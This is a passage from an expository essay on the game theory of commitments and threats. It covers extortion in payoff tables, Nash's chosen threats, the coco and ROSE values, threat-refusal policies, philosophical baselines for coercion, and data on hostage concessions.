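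DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or predict each other's commitments accurately. Alice's choice of a minimum therefore depends on what she believes Bob has already done. If Bob knows she will give way, he commits to 7 and she gets 3. A minimum of 5 gets her 5 if Bob is still free to adjust, and nothing if he has already committed to 7. The minimum is therefore better if she thinks there is less than a 40 per cent chance that he has already committed. Announcing it can lower that chance, but only if the announcement reaches Bob before he commits and he hasn't closed his own channel.

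## Threats that change the agreement without being carried out

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program fights if Bob insists on too much, which protects her half of the surplus. A player can also use such a punishment to extort something the other player would otherwise have kept. In the Work–Rest game, extortion requires a fallback action more damaging than Rest.

### An action that only does damage

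Suppose player 1 also has a third action, Harm.

| | Player 2 Works | Player 2 Rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Works** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 Rests** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 Harms** | 5, −4 | 1, −2 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets one unit less from Harm than from Rest. Without commitments, player 2 can therefore ignore Harm. Both players Rest and get 2 each, as before.

With a commitment device, player 1 can name the outcome where it Rests and player 2 Works, with payoffs (6, 0), and choose Harm as its fallback. If player 2 doesn't match, the best it can do is Rest and get −2. Matching gives it 0, so it matches and Works. Player 1 loses nothing by making the threat, because player 2 complies and the device never carries it out.

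Adding Harm to player 1's options lowers player 2's security level from 2 to −2 and leaves player 1's at 2. Conditional commitments can now support outcomes on the efficient frontier as far as (6, 0), instead of only as far as (5.6, 2). Player 2 can therefore get less than the 2 it would get if neither player could commit. One equilibrium, in which player 2 always Works and player 1 Rests or Harms with equal probability, even gives payoffs of (5.5, −2).

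These are only possibilities, because Harm adds equilibria without removing any. Both players can still name (5, 5). If player 2 is sure to name it, player 1 gets 5 by matching and only 1 by making a threat that fails.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but also make threats more efficient. Among other arrangements, the essay considers a powerful arbitrator that verifies commitments but punishes nobody. It assumes that agents would support such an arbitrator if they expected to benefit from being able to make voluntary commitments. Player 2 might not expect to benefit, because an arbitrator that verified every commitment would also make player 1's threat credible.

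### Leaders who commit to reactions

Harm helps player 1 only if the commitment is conditional. If player 1 committed to Harm unconditionally, player 2 would Rest and player 1 would get a payoff of 1.

Hall-Andersen, Landis and Schwartzbach study leaders who commit through smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In the simplest such game, the leader commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and chooses its best reply. If player 1 leads, the result depends on what player 1 can commit to.

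| What player 1 can commit to | Its best commitment | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Rest | 2, 2 |
| A reaction, without Harm | If player 2 Works, Work with probability 0.4 and otherwise Rest; if player 2 Rests, Rest | 5.6, 2 |
| A reaction, with Harm | If player 2 Works, Rest; if player 2 Rests, Harm | 6, 0 |

Being able to commit to a reaction raises player 1's payoff from 2 to 5.6 without making player 2 worse off. Adding Harm raises player 1's payoff further, to 6, but lowers player 2's from 2 to 0, so their total payoff falls from 7.6 to 6.

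### Nash's theory of chosen threats

The leader gets this much because the follower can only react. If both players can make threats and neither can dictate the terms, they need some other way to settle on an agreement. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his earlier bargaining theory to this case.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's theory as a game with two stages. In the first stage, each player independently commits to a threat, which may be a lottery over that player's actions. The payoffs the players would get if both threats were carried out become the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players receive the payoffs that the Nash bargaining rule selects for that disagreement point.

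Nash also modelled the second stage as a game in which the players make demands simultaneously and carry out their threats if the demands are incompatible. This game has many equilibria, for the same reason that many pairs of matching names are equilibria in the folk theorem. Nash obtained a single solution by making the limits of what the players can jointly get slightly uncertain, then letting that uncertainty shrink to zero.

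The calculation is simple if the players can make side payments. Player 1 then gets (M + d₁ − d₂)/2, as before, where M is the highest total payoff. Player 1 therefore wants to maximize d₁ − d₂, the difference between the disagreement payoffs, and player 2 wants to minimize it, so this is a zero-sum game. The table shows player 1's payoff minus player 2's in the Harm game.

| | Player 2 Works | Player 2 Rests |
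|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Works** | 0 | −6 |
| **Player 1 Rests** | 6 | 0 |
| **Player 1 Harms** | 9 | 3 |

Harm gives the largest difference between player 1's payoff and player 2's in both columns, so player 1 threatens to Harm. Player 2 threatens to Rest, which limits the difference to 3. The highest total is 10, so player 1 gets (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. They both Work, and player 2 pays 1.5 to player 1. If player 1 couldn't Harm, both would threaten to Rest, the difference would be 0, and each would get 5.

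Player 1 gains from the threat because carrying it out would hurt player 2 more than player 1. Compared with both players Resting, it would lower player 1's payoff by one unit and player 2's by four. In general, if carrying out a threat would lower its maker's payoff by c and its victim's by h, making the threat changes the maker's payoff under the agreement by (h − c)/2, which is 1.5 here. Under Nash's theory, a threat that would hurt its maker more than its victim is worthless.

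That limit disappears if player 1 can commit first to a final demand. As long as player 2 believes the threat, player 1 can then push player 2 almost down to its security level, however much carrying out the threat would hurt player 1. With Harm, player 1 can demand that both Work and that player 2 pay 7, which leaves player 2 with −2. The table compares the results when side payments are possible.

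| | Without Harm | With Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **No commitments or payments** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Nash's chosen threats** | 5, 5 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| **Player 1 commits first to a final demand** | 8, 2 | 12, −2 |

Under Nash's theory, player 2 is still better off than without commitments, because its share of the gains from cooperation is larger than its loss from the threat. If Harm still left player 1 with 1 but pushed player 2 below −5, player 2 would get less than 2 from the agreement and would be better off if nobody could commit.

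Without side payments, player 1's threat has no effect on Nash's solution in this game. Player 1 can then get more than 5 only by moving along the frontier towards (6, 0), where player 2 loses five units for every unit player 1 gains. With Harm as the threat, the Nash rule still selects (5, 5), and it would give player 1 more only if Harm pushed player 2's payoff below −15. Side payments help players share the gains from cooperation, but they also make extortion more profitable.

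### Splitting a game into cooperation and competition

Nash's theory of chosen threats is one of several. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) show that several of these theories, including those by Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same answer for two players who know all the payoffs and can make side payments. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai also proved the commitment folk theorem with two coauthors. They argue that because such theorems allow so many equilibria, game theory should recommend one as a focal point.

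They recommend the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. To calculate it, they split the payoffs in each cell of the game into two parts. One part gives both players the average of their payoffs, so their interests are identical. The other part gives each player half the amount by which its payoff exceeds or falls short of the other player's, so their interests are directly opposed. If player 1 Harms and player 2 Rests, for example, the payoffs of (1, −2) split into (−0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5).

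The players get the best result in the first part, here (5, 5), plus the result of competing in the second, here (1.5, −1.5). The sum is (6.5, 3.5), the same as in Nash's theory. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a short account of the same idea, notes that a computer can calculate this value quickly because both parts are easy to solve.

The competitive part often contains no threat in the ordinary sense. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share the customers.

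| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 at the airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Seller 1 at the beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

Without an agreement, both sellers would go to the beach, where seller 1 would earn $50 and seller 2 would earn $100. Under the coco value, seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 pays seller 1 $55, so they end up with $95 and $145. Going to the beach is also each seller's best threat, so each gets half of the $90 they gain by cooperating. In the Harm game, however, player 1's best threat is something it would never do otherwise.

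The agreement between these theories is weaker evidence for chosen threats than it may seem. Nash's theory and two of the others first let the players choose threats and then apply a bargaining rule to the result. Their rules differ, but with side payments all three split the gains equally. Someone who thinks threats shouldn't affect the terms would reject the first step, which all three theories share.

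### Why the axioms reward Harm

Kalai and Kalai also give an argument from axioms, in which threats aren't assumed at the start. They prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies six conditions. Four of these are enough to give player 1 its 6.5 in the Harm game:

- The players get the highest possible total.
- Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
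- A player never gains by losing one of its actions.
- A player who is ahead of the other in every possible outcome gets at least as large a share.

To see why, suppose player 2 had an extra option that gave (6.5, 3.5) whatever player 1 did. Gaining an action never reduces a player's share, so player 2 would get at least as much as before. The highest total is still 10, so player 1 would get no more than before.

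If we now take away Work and Rest from player 1, so that it can only Harm, its share can't increase. The possible outcomes are now (5, −4), (1, −2) and (6.5, 3.5), and player 1 is ahead by at least 3 in all of them. It must therefore get at least 3 more than player 2, which means at least 6.5 of the total of 10. Neither change could have increased player 1's share, so it must get at least 6.5 in the original game too. A mirror-image argument, in which player 2 can only Rest, guarantees player 2 at least 3.5.

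The condition about losing actions prevents an arbitrator from ignoring Harm and giving each player 5, which the arbitrator might prefer. Otherwise, in the game with the extra option, player 1 would get at most 5 if it kept all its actions but at least 6.5 if it could only Harm, so it would gain by getting rid of Work and Rest. The condition removes this incentive, but does so by giving player 1 the benefit of the threat from the start.

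Kalai and Kalai describe their conditions as principles of efficiency, fairness and stability. The case for stability is stronger here than the case for fairness, since player 1 contributes nothing extra to the project and gets a larger share only because it could hurt player 2. Kalai and Kalai intend the value mainly as a guide for arbitrators, or for players who want to settle a matter themselves, and don't claim that it describes how people bargain.

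Their theory covers only two players. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a formula that works for any number of players and matches the coco value when there are two. They observe that economists have rarely applied values of this kind, partly because the value for larger groups was hard to compute from its earlier definition.

### When either player might be stubborn

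Abreu and Pearce reach Nash's solution without an arbitrator or axioms about fairness. In their model, two players play the same game every period while they bargain. At any time, they can sign a binding contract that fixes their payoffs from then on. If both players are known to be rational, almost any efficient agreement is possible, as in the folk theorem.

Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is stubborn. In the simplest version, a stubborn player always makes the same demand, never accepts less, and takes the same action every period until the other gives in. A rational player can pretend to be stubborn. If both do this with incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in.

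Suppose the players in the Harm game can make side payments and have 10 to divide each period. Player 2 demands 5 and Rests while it waits. The table shows three positions that player 1 could take. A player's cost of waiting is what the other player offers it minus what it gets while they disagree.

| Player 1's position | Cost of waiting for player 1 | Cost of waiting for player 2 | Who has the advantage |
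|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 6.5 and Rest | 3 | 1.5 | Player 2 |
| Demand 6.5 and Harm | 4 | 5.5 | Player 1 |
| Demand 9 and Harm | 4 | 3 | Player 2 |

When player 1 demands 6.5 and Harms, player 2 loses 5.5 a period by waiting and would gain only 1.5 a period if player 1 gave in. Player 2 is willing to wait only if player 1 is quite likely to give in soon. So if player 1 keeps holding out, player 2 quickly becomes convinced that player 1 is stubborn. Player 1 becomes convinced more slowly that player 2 is stubborn. In equilibrium, both must become certain at the same moment, so player 2 makes up the difference by often giving in at the very start.

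Player 2 gives in immediately more often when stubbornness is less likely. If each player, having taken its position, has a 1 in 100 chance of being stubborn, player 2 gives in immediately about 72 per cent of the time. This rises to 92 per cent when the chance is 1 in 10,000, and to 98 per cent when it is 1 in a million.

Player 1 needs both the threat and a moderate demand. If it Rests while it waits, player 2 can hold out more easily. If it demands 9, it offers player 2 so little that player 2 loses less by refusing. With side payments, the player who asks for the smaller gain over the disagreement payoffs has the advantage.

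Abreu and Pearce prove that a player can secure almost the payoff it would get in Nash's theory by making the demand and taking the action that Nash recommends. As the chance that a player is stubborn shrinks to zero, the players' expected payoffs approach Nash's solution, which is (6.5, 3.5) here. This holds even if stubborn players can follow complicated strategies that react to the other player's actions.

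In this model, player 1 may have to Harm. When the probability of stubbornness is 1 in 100, player 2 doesn't give in immediately about 28 per cent of the time, and player 1 then Harms until one of them concedes. Surrogate goals, discussed below, are one proposal for making such failures less damaging.

A small chance that an opponent is stubborn selects Nash's solution only if the players hold certain beliefs about how stubborn opponents behave. Abreu and Pearce assume that a stubborn player announces its strategy truthfully at the start, so the opponent only has to decide whether that player is stubborn or pretending. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, lets players be unsure which kind of stubborn opponent they face. He shows that, for any initial beliefs, one can add kinds of stubborn player, without making stubbornness more likely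 overall, so that almost every efficient outcome above the security levels becomes possible again.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer another basis for the solution by formalising a suggestion that Nash made but didn't pursue. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's original model, where a player whose threat fails must carry it out even though doing so no longer serves any purpose.

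### Paying for the means to do harm

If people can get paid for not causing harm, they may look for new ways to cause it. Economists raised this objection soon after Coase argued that people could reach efficient outcomes by bargaining. In 1964, Stanislaw Wellisz suggested that people might threaten to start harmful businesses just to collect bribes. Mumey argued in 1971 that people have an incentive to acquire the means of harm so that they can be paid not to use them.

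In Coase's example, the farmer pays the rancher to keep cattle off the crops, which compensates the rancher for lost grazing. Suppose instead that a neighbour has no use for the grazing but could spend 1 to drive cattle onto the land and cause 10 in damage. The neighbour wouldn't do this without a commitment. If the neighbour can commit to doing so unless paid, Nash's theory has the farmer pay (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 to prevent it. The crops are safe and the outcome is efficient, but the neighbour now has a reason to spend up to 4.5 on cattle that nobody needs.

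In the Harm game, player 1 would pay up to 1.5 to acquire Harm under Nash's theory, and up to 4 if it could commit first to a final demand. Player 2 would pay just as much to prevent player 1 from acquiring Harm, and none of this spending would make the project more productive.

The problem gets worse if both players can acquire Harm. Suppose it costs 1 to acquire, works the same way for both players, and leaves both with −3 if they use it on each other. When both have it, the threats cancel out and they split the 10 equally. Subtracting the cost of acquiring Harm gives these payoffs:

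| | Player 2 doesn't acquire Harm | Player 2 acquires Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 doesn't acquire Harm** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 5.5 |
| **Player 1 acquires Harm** | 5.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by acquiring Harm whatever the other does, so both acquire it and get 4 instead of 5. They also have more to lose if bargaining breaks down, because they would then get −3 each instead of 2.

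Kalai and Kalai's formula also rewards useful investments. In a variant of the hot-dog example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, and the two are equally likely. If neither seller knows the weather in advance, seller 1 still gets $95 on average and seller 2 gets $145. If seller 1 knows the weather and shares the information, seller 2, who earns more per hot dog, can take the airport on cloudy days. The average total then rises by $20 to $260. Seller 1 gets $115 and seller 2 still gets $145, so seller 1 receives the full value of the information. The formula gives people a reason to invest in anything that improves their position, whether or not it helps anyone else.

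The incentive to acquire Harm disappears if the disagreement point is fixed at the outcome the players would reach without commitments. John Harsanyi and Selten distinguish such "fixed threats" from "variable threats", which the players choose. If the disagreement point is always (2, 2), each player gets 5 whether or not it has Harm, so neither would give up anything to acquire it. Both players in the last table would accept this rule before either acquired Harm. But a player who alone had Harm would lose 1.5 by accepting the rule, so it would have a reason to insist on variable threats. Whether the other player can refuse to bargain on those terms is discussed below.

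### Price promises that hurt buyers

Commitments can also hurt people who aren't party to them, such as the customers of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Kalai and colleagues point out that when competing sellers all make this promise, charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's best choice whatever the others do.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and 10 − p customers buy it at price p. Customers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. A single seller would charge 5 and earn 25. Without price matching, a shop charging 5 would lose all its customers to one charging 4.99, so the shops keep undercutting each other until the price reaches zero.

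Now suppose both shops promise to match the lower price. If both post a price of 5, each earns 12.5. If one shop cuts its price to 4, its rival matches the cut immediately, so the shop takes no customers from it. Each then sells to three customers and earns 12. If the rival posts a lower price, a shop that posts 5 matches it and still gets half the customers. Neither shop can therefore do better than to post 5.

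The promise is a threat against the other shop, and neither shop has to carry it out. The customers' combined benefit would be 50 at a price of zero, but it is only 12.5 at a price of 5. The shops earn 25 between them, and the remaining 12.5 is lost because some people no longer buy a product that would cost nothing to provide. So an agreement can be efficient for the players who make it but inefficient once everyone else is counted.

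Szentes (2009) shows in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* that sellers can collude in this way even when their products and customers differ. In his example, half the customers value firm 1's product at 8 and firm 2's at 5. The other half value firm 2's product at 9 and firm 1's at 6. Both products cost nothing to make.

Each firm offers a contract that depends on the other firm's contract and on what the customer reports about their preferences. If the other firm offers the expected contract, firm 1 charges 8 to customers who prefer its product, firm 2 charges 9 to those who prefer its own, and each charges 10 to everyone else. If the other firm offers any other contract, each firm cuts its price to 1. Customers have no reason to lie, and they pay the full value of what they buy.

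Together, the firms earn an average of 8.5 per customer, the most they could earn. A firm that changed its contract would face a rival charging 1. It could then charge its own customers at most 4, for an average of 2, compared with the 4 or 4.5 it gets by colluding. Szentes gives the price without these contracts as 1. That seems too low, because each firm could charge somewhat more than its rival without losing the customers who prefer its product. Even so, competition would leave customers some surplus, all of which they lose under the contracts.

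The firms must be able to see each other's prices or contracts. Szentes notes that if shops had to rely on customers to report a competitor's price, only the competitive price could be sustained. He also proves a folk theorem for sellers whose contracts can depend on each other's, and concludes that the law should prohibit such contracts in some markets. But a general ban would also remove useful agreements that rely on the same kind of conditional commitment, such as trade treaties in which each country promises low tariffs to any country that promises the same in return.

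## Refusing threats, and telling a threat from an offer

A ban on harmful contracts needs someone to enforce it. A player can protect itself without a ban if others know it refuses to pay.

### The case for never paying

In the Harm game, player 1 gets 6 from its threat because player 2 accepts 0 to avoid −2. But if player 1 knows beforehand that player 2 will name only (5, 5), it has no reason to make the threat, which would leave it with 1 instead of the 5 it gets by naming (5, 5).

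Player 2 doesn't have to refuse every time. If it gives way with probability q, the threat is worth 6q + (1 − q) to player 1, which is more than 5 only if q is above 80 per cent. If both players would otherwise Rest and get 2 each, the threat is worth making when q is above 20 per cent.

Refusing looks like a mistake once the threat has been made, but two decision theories still recommend it. Under updateless decision theory, agents should be updateless in the sense Kokotajlo describes. An agent following functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the minds of people who predict it.

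Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who holds a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays $1,000, and she can't stop it afterwards. She predicts perfectly whether the victim would pay, and she starts the program only if the victim would. An agent who considers only what it can still change pays $1,000 to save $1 million. But an agent who would refuse never receives the demand, so it loses nothing.

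This argument works only if the threatener predicts the victim's policy and responds to it. Suppose the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability a, whether the victim would pay or refuse. A victim who would pay loses $1,000 with probability a, and a victim who would refuse loses $1 million with probability 1 − a. Refusing is better only if a is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. If the secret would cost the victim only $2,000, refusing would be better whenever a is above two-thirds. So the case for refusing is weakest when a small payment would prevent a large loss, which is also when a victim is most tempted to pay.

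### Refusing by degrees

A player who rejects every demand they consider unfair will also reject offers from people who honestly see fairness differently. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looks for a policy that lets the player make deals with these people without rewarding greed.

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. They get (12, 12) if both cooperate throughout and (8, 8) if both defect throughout. Suppose player 2 will agree only to a plan in which it defects once and player 1 never does, which gives (9, 14). He thinks player 1 should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it nothing better.

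Suppose player 2 sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. If player 1 accepted that outcome, other players would have a reason to adopt the same belief. But player 1 can safely accept (10, 11), because player 2 then gets less than the 12 it would get by agreeing to (12, 12). Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in the deal you consider fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

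Yudkowsky's post gives no formula, but later accounts apply the idea to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units and both players get nothing if the responder says no. Suppose the responder thinks 5 is fair and is offered 4. If it accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better by offering 5. The same calculation works for lower offers.

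| Offer to the responder | Accepted with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A proposer who cares only about its own payoff will offer 5, and nothing is lost. Losses come from sincere disagreement about what is fair. Suppose player 1 believes that it deserves 6 and player 2 believes in equal shares. If player 1 proposes to keep 6, together they lose 1.67 on average. If player 2 proposes 5 each, player 1 thinks player 2 deserves only 4 and accepts with probability just under 4/5, so they lose 2 on average. In general, if the proposer keeps k and the responder thinks the proposer deserves only f, they lose 10(1 − f/k) on average. If both players always refused splits they considered unfair,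 they would lose all 10 whoever proposed.

The probability of accepting also has to depend on the proposer's alternatives after a refusal. Yudkowsky warns that worse terms won't discourage a trading partner who can get the same deal elsewhere. If a rejected proposer can get 2 elsewhere, the responder has to accept an offer of 4 less than three-quarters of the time. The probability also depends on what other responders do. If half of them always accept 4, the rest have to accept it less than two-thirds of the time to make the low offer unprofitable, and they lose more whenever the disagreement is sincere.

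In the discussion below the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets the share that the other player considers fair for it. In Yudkowsky's example, the players get (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the earlier example with two joint projects, a player who believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and one who believes in the Nash solution would get (5, 2.5), whereas Kokotajlo's two early committers would punish each other.

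But under Armstrong's rule, a player's own idea of fairness affects only what the other player gets, so a player can claim nearly everything, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Other commenters pointed out that even a slight taste for harming others would then spoil the result. In Yudkowsky's version, a player that makes a greedier claim loses some of its own payoff. A smaller penalty wastes less when players are sincere, but it is also a weaker deterrent to insincere claims.

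### A bargaining rule built to resist threats

These policies all start from some idea of a fair outcome. The coco value is a poor choice for a player who wants to discourage threats, because it rewards player 1 for having Harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* attributes this to the contest used to calculate the value, in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's.

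In 2022, a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed a replacement called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players and side payments, it works as follows:

1. Player 1 moves first and commits to an action. Player 2 will reply in its own interest, so player 1 pays it just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. The most player 1 can keep in this way is its claim, s₁.
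2. The players swap roles, which gives player 2's claim, s₂.
3. The players choose the outcome with the highest total, M. Each gets the average of two amounts, its own claim and what the other's claim would leave it.

Player 1 therefore gets (M + s₁ − s₂)/2. This is the formula from Nash's theory of chosen threats, with the claims in place of the disagreement payoffs. The table shows how to calculate player 1's claim in the Harm game. The last row adds an action I call Selective Harm, which has the same effect as Rest if player 2 Works and as Harm if player 2 Rests.

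| Player 1 commits to | Highest total | What player 2 could get by itself | Player 1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Rest | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Harm | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Selective Harm | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Player 2's claim is 4. Without Selective Harm, player 1's claim is also 4, so each player gets 5. Harm doesn't help player 1 because it takes 4 from player 2 whatever player 2 does. Player 1 can pay player 2 less, but also has less to collect. If Harm took 10 from player 2 instead of 4, player 1 would get 9.5 under Nash's theory but still only 5 under the ROSE value.

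Selective Harm raises player 1's claim to 6, and the players then get (6, 4). It does damage only if player 2 fails to comply, so it lowers what player 2 can get by itself without reducing the total that player 1 can collect. The ROSE value's main weakness, which its author acknowledges, is that a player can gain this way. That matters a great deal here because a conditional commitment with Harm as the fallback does the same thing as Selective Harm. The ROSE value does limit the gain. More severe damage wouldn't raise player 1's share, and no player can get more than the highest payoff it could have had without side payments. For player 1 that is 6, compared with the 12 it could get by committing first to a final demand.

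The rule extends to games without side payments, although it may then select several points. Each is at least as good for both players as a coin toss in which the winner picks their favourite outcome and the loser can refuse anything worse for them than no deal. In the two-project example, the coin toss gives (7, 2), which is already efficient, so the rule selects it. If player 2 stood to lose 100 units without an agreement, instead of nothing, the Nash rule would move from (5, 3.33) to (10, 0), while the ROSE value would stay at (7, 2). The ROSE value thus protects player 2 from the worse disagreement point, but it gives player 2 less in the original game than the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do.

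Diffractor proves that when one player acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution with certain properties. One is that each player gets at least what it can secure alone. Another is that the solution stays the same if a player gains the power to destroy the other's payoff, whatever the other does, without lowering its own. There is no equally convincing proof for games in which both players act.

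The one-sided case also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that is worth 6 to a customer and nothing to the baker, who can hand it over or throw it away. The customer's claim is 6 and the baker's is 0, so the baker gets nothing for the bread. In effect, the rule treats "pay me or I'll bin it" as a threat. Now suppose they each name a price and the sale takes place only if the prices match. The baker can claim 6 by naming 6, the customer can claim 6 by naming 0, and they split the gain equally. The rule gives a different answer for the same loaf because the second version counts holding out for a price as one of the baker's ordinary actions.

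### Which baseline makes it a threat

Armstrong ran into the same problem in a 2013 post, *Duller blackmail definitions*. He starts with a natural test: a proposal is blackmail if the proposer commits to something it wouldn't do if it knew the other side would never comply. A threat to publish love letters that would embarrass both parties meets this test. But so does ordinary haggling. Suppose an owner values an object at £9 and commits to rejecting any offer below £10. If he knew the buyer would never go above £9.50, he would rather sell at that price. Armstrong came to think that the difference between extortion and trade depends on the default outcome against which the parties measure a proposal.

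Philosophers call this default the baseline. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick argues that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the recipient's choice worse than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. "Expected" can mean what would probably happen or what morality requires. Nozick's example is an owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick says that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so Nozick calls the proposal a threat.

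Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies more openly on morality. He argues that a proposal coerces someone only if they have no reasonable alternative to accepting it and the proposer has no right to make it. The baseline for judging the proposal is therefore what the proposer owes the recipient, regardless of what would have happened without the proposal.

These baselines give the same answer for Harm. Player 1 wouldn't use it without a commitment, and most people would say that player 1 has no right to. They give different answers for Coase's rancher, who gains 6 from grazing that costs the farmer 10. Suppose the rancher proposes to keep the cattle away for a payment of 8. Compared with what would otherwise happen, this is an offer that saves the farmer 2, because grazing is profitable and the cattle would graze without a deal. But if the farmer has a right to undamaged crops, it is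 a threat to violate that right. Both views are reasonable, and Nozick's tie-breaker doesn't help if the rancher sincerely believes that his family has a right to graze there.

If the farmer treats the proposal as a threat and refuses on principle, he loses 10 instead of 8, and the rancher gets 6 instead of 8. A court can settle whether the proposal is a threat or an offer by deciding who holds the right. Players without a common court will each prefer the baseline that favours them, just as they preferred different bargaining rules.

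Even if player 1 doesn't threaten Harm, the players can dispute whether its demand is extortion. In the Work–Rest game, for example, player 1 could claim the outcome worth (5.5, 2.5) by committing first. Player 2 would get 0.5 more than with no deal but 2.5 less than with an equal division. Under Yudkowsky's policy, player 2 resists any deal that gives player 1 more than its fair share at player 2's expense, whether the fallback is Harm or Rest. Player 2 therefore doesn't have to decide whether the demand is extortion, but it needs a fair point in place of a baseline, and player 1 can dispute that too.

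### When refusal meets an opponent who won't adjust

A policy of refusing threats is a commitment, and it works only on players who learn about it before they make their own commitments. If player 1 has already bound itself to Harm, player 2 only hurts itself by refusing. The policy can therefore become part of a commitment race.

Each side may also see itself as the one resisting a threat. In Chicken, a driver who plans to Dare can argue that the other driver's best reply is to Swerve, so any announcement that the other will Dare too is a threat to ignore. If both drivers reason this way, both Dare and each gets −9. They can't use the principle "never give in to threats" to work out who is threatening whom until they agree on who has the right to go first.

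Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how many threateners adjust to the victim's policy. Suppose player 2 in the Harm game chooses a policy before it knows whom it will meet. Players who adjust will threaten only a victim who pays, and will otherwise Rest, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2. Players who don't adjust will always threaten, and player 2 gets −2 if they carry out the threat. If a fraction b of threateners don't adjust, a player who always refuses expects 2(1 − b) − 2b, and one who always pays gets 0. Refusing is therefore better if b is below 1/2. If player 2 got −20 instead of −2, refusing would be better only if b were below 1/11.

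If Player 2 refuses only the threateners who adjust, every threatener has a reason to become someone who doesn't adjust, or to look like one. This is a problem even though Player 2 would give in only when refusing can't deter anyone. Yudkowsky similarly warns, in discussing graded refusal, that players shouldn't tailor the deals they accept to the other side in a way that rewards it for skewed claims about fairness. Refusing every threatener avoids this problem, but the player sometimes suffers a threat that a small concession would have prevented.

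Deterrence does a refuser no harm only if no threats are ever carried out. If players misread each other's policies, or a program makes a threat by accident, the refuser suffers the full damage each time. Graded refusal causes similar losses, since both players lose the deal whenever the lottery results in refusal.

### What happens when governments refuse to pay kidnappers

Some governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, say they make no concessions to terrorists who take hostages. This offers a rough test of whether refusing deters threats and whether paying encourages them.

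Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they granted concessions. They then modelled the number of kidnappings over time, allowing the underlying rate to shift at certain points. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, studied three types of hostage-taking and also found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

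These estimates support the claim that payment invites more threats, but they come from records of events, not an experiment. A group growing stronger may both win more concessions and kidnap more people, so the estimates could overstate the effect of concessions.

In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) is more doubtful about deterrence. Research he helped conduct in the 1970s at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and whether kidnappings continued. He also counted victims by nationality in a database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016.

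| Nationality of victims | Kidnappings | Policy, as Jenkins describes it |
|---|---|---|
| American | 356 | no concessions |
| British | 149 | no concessions |
| French | 143 | presumed to pay regularly |
| German | 108 | presumed to pay regularly |

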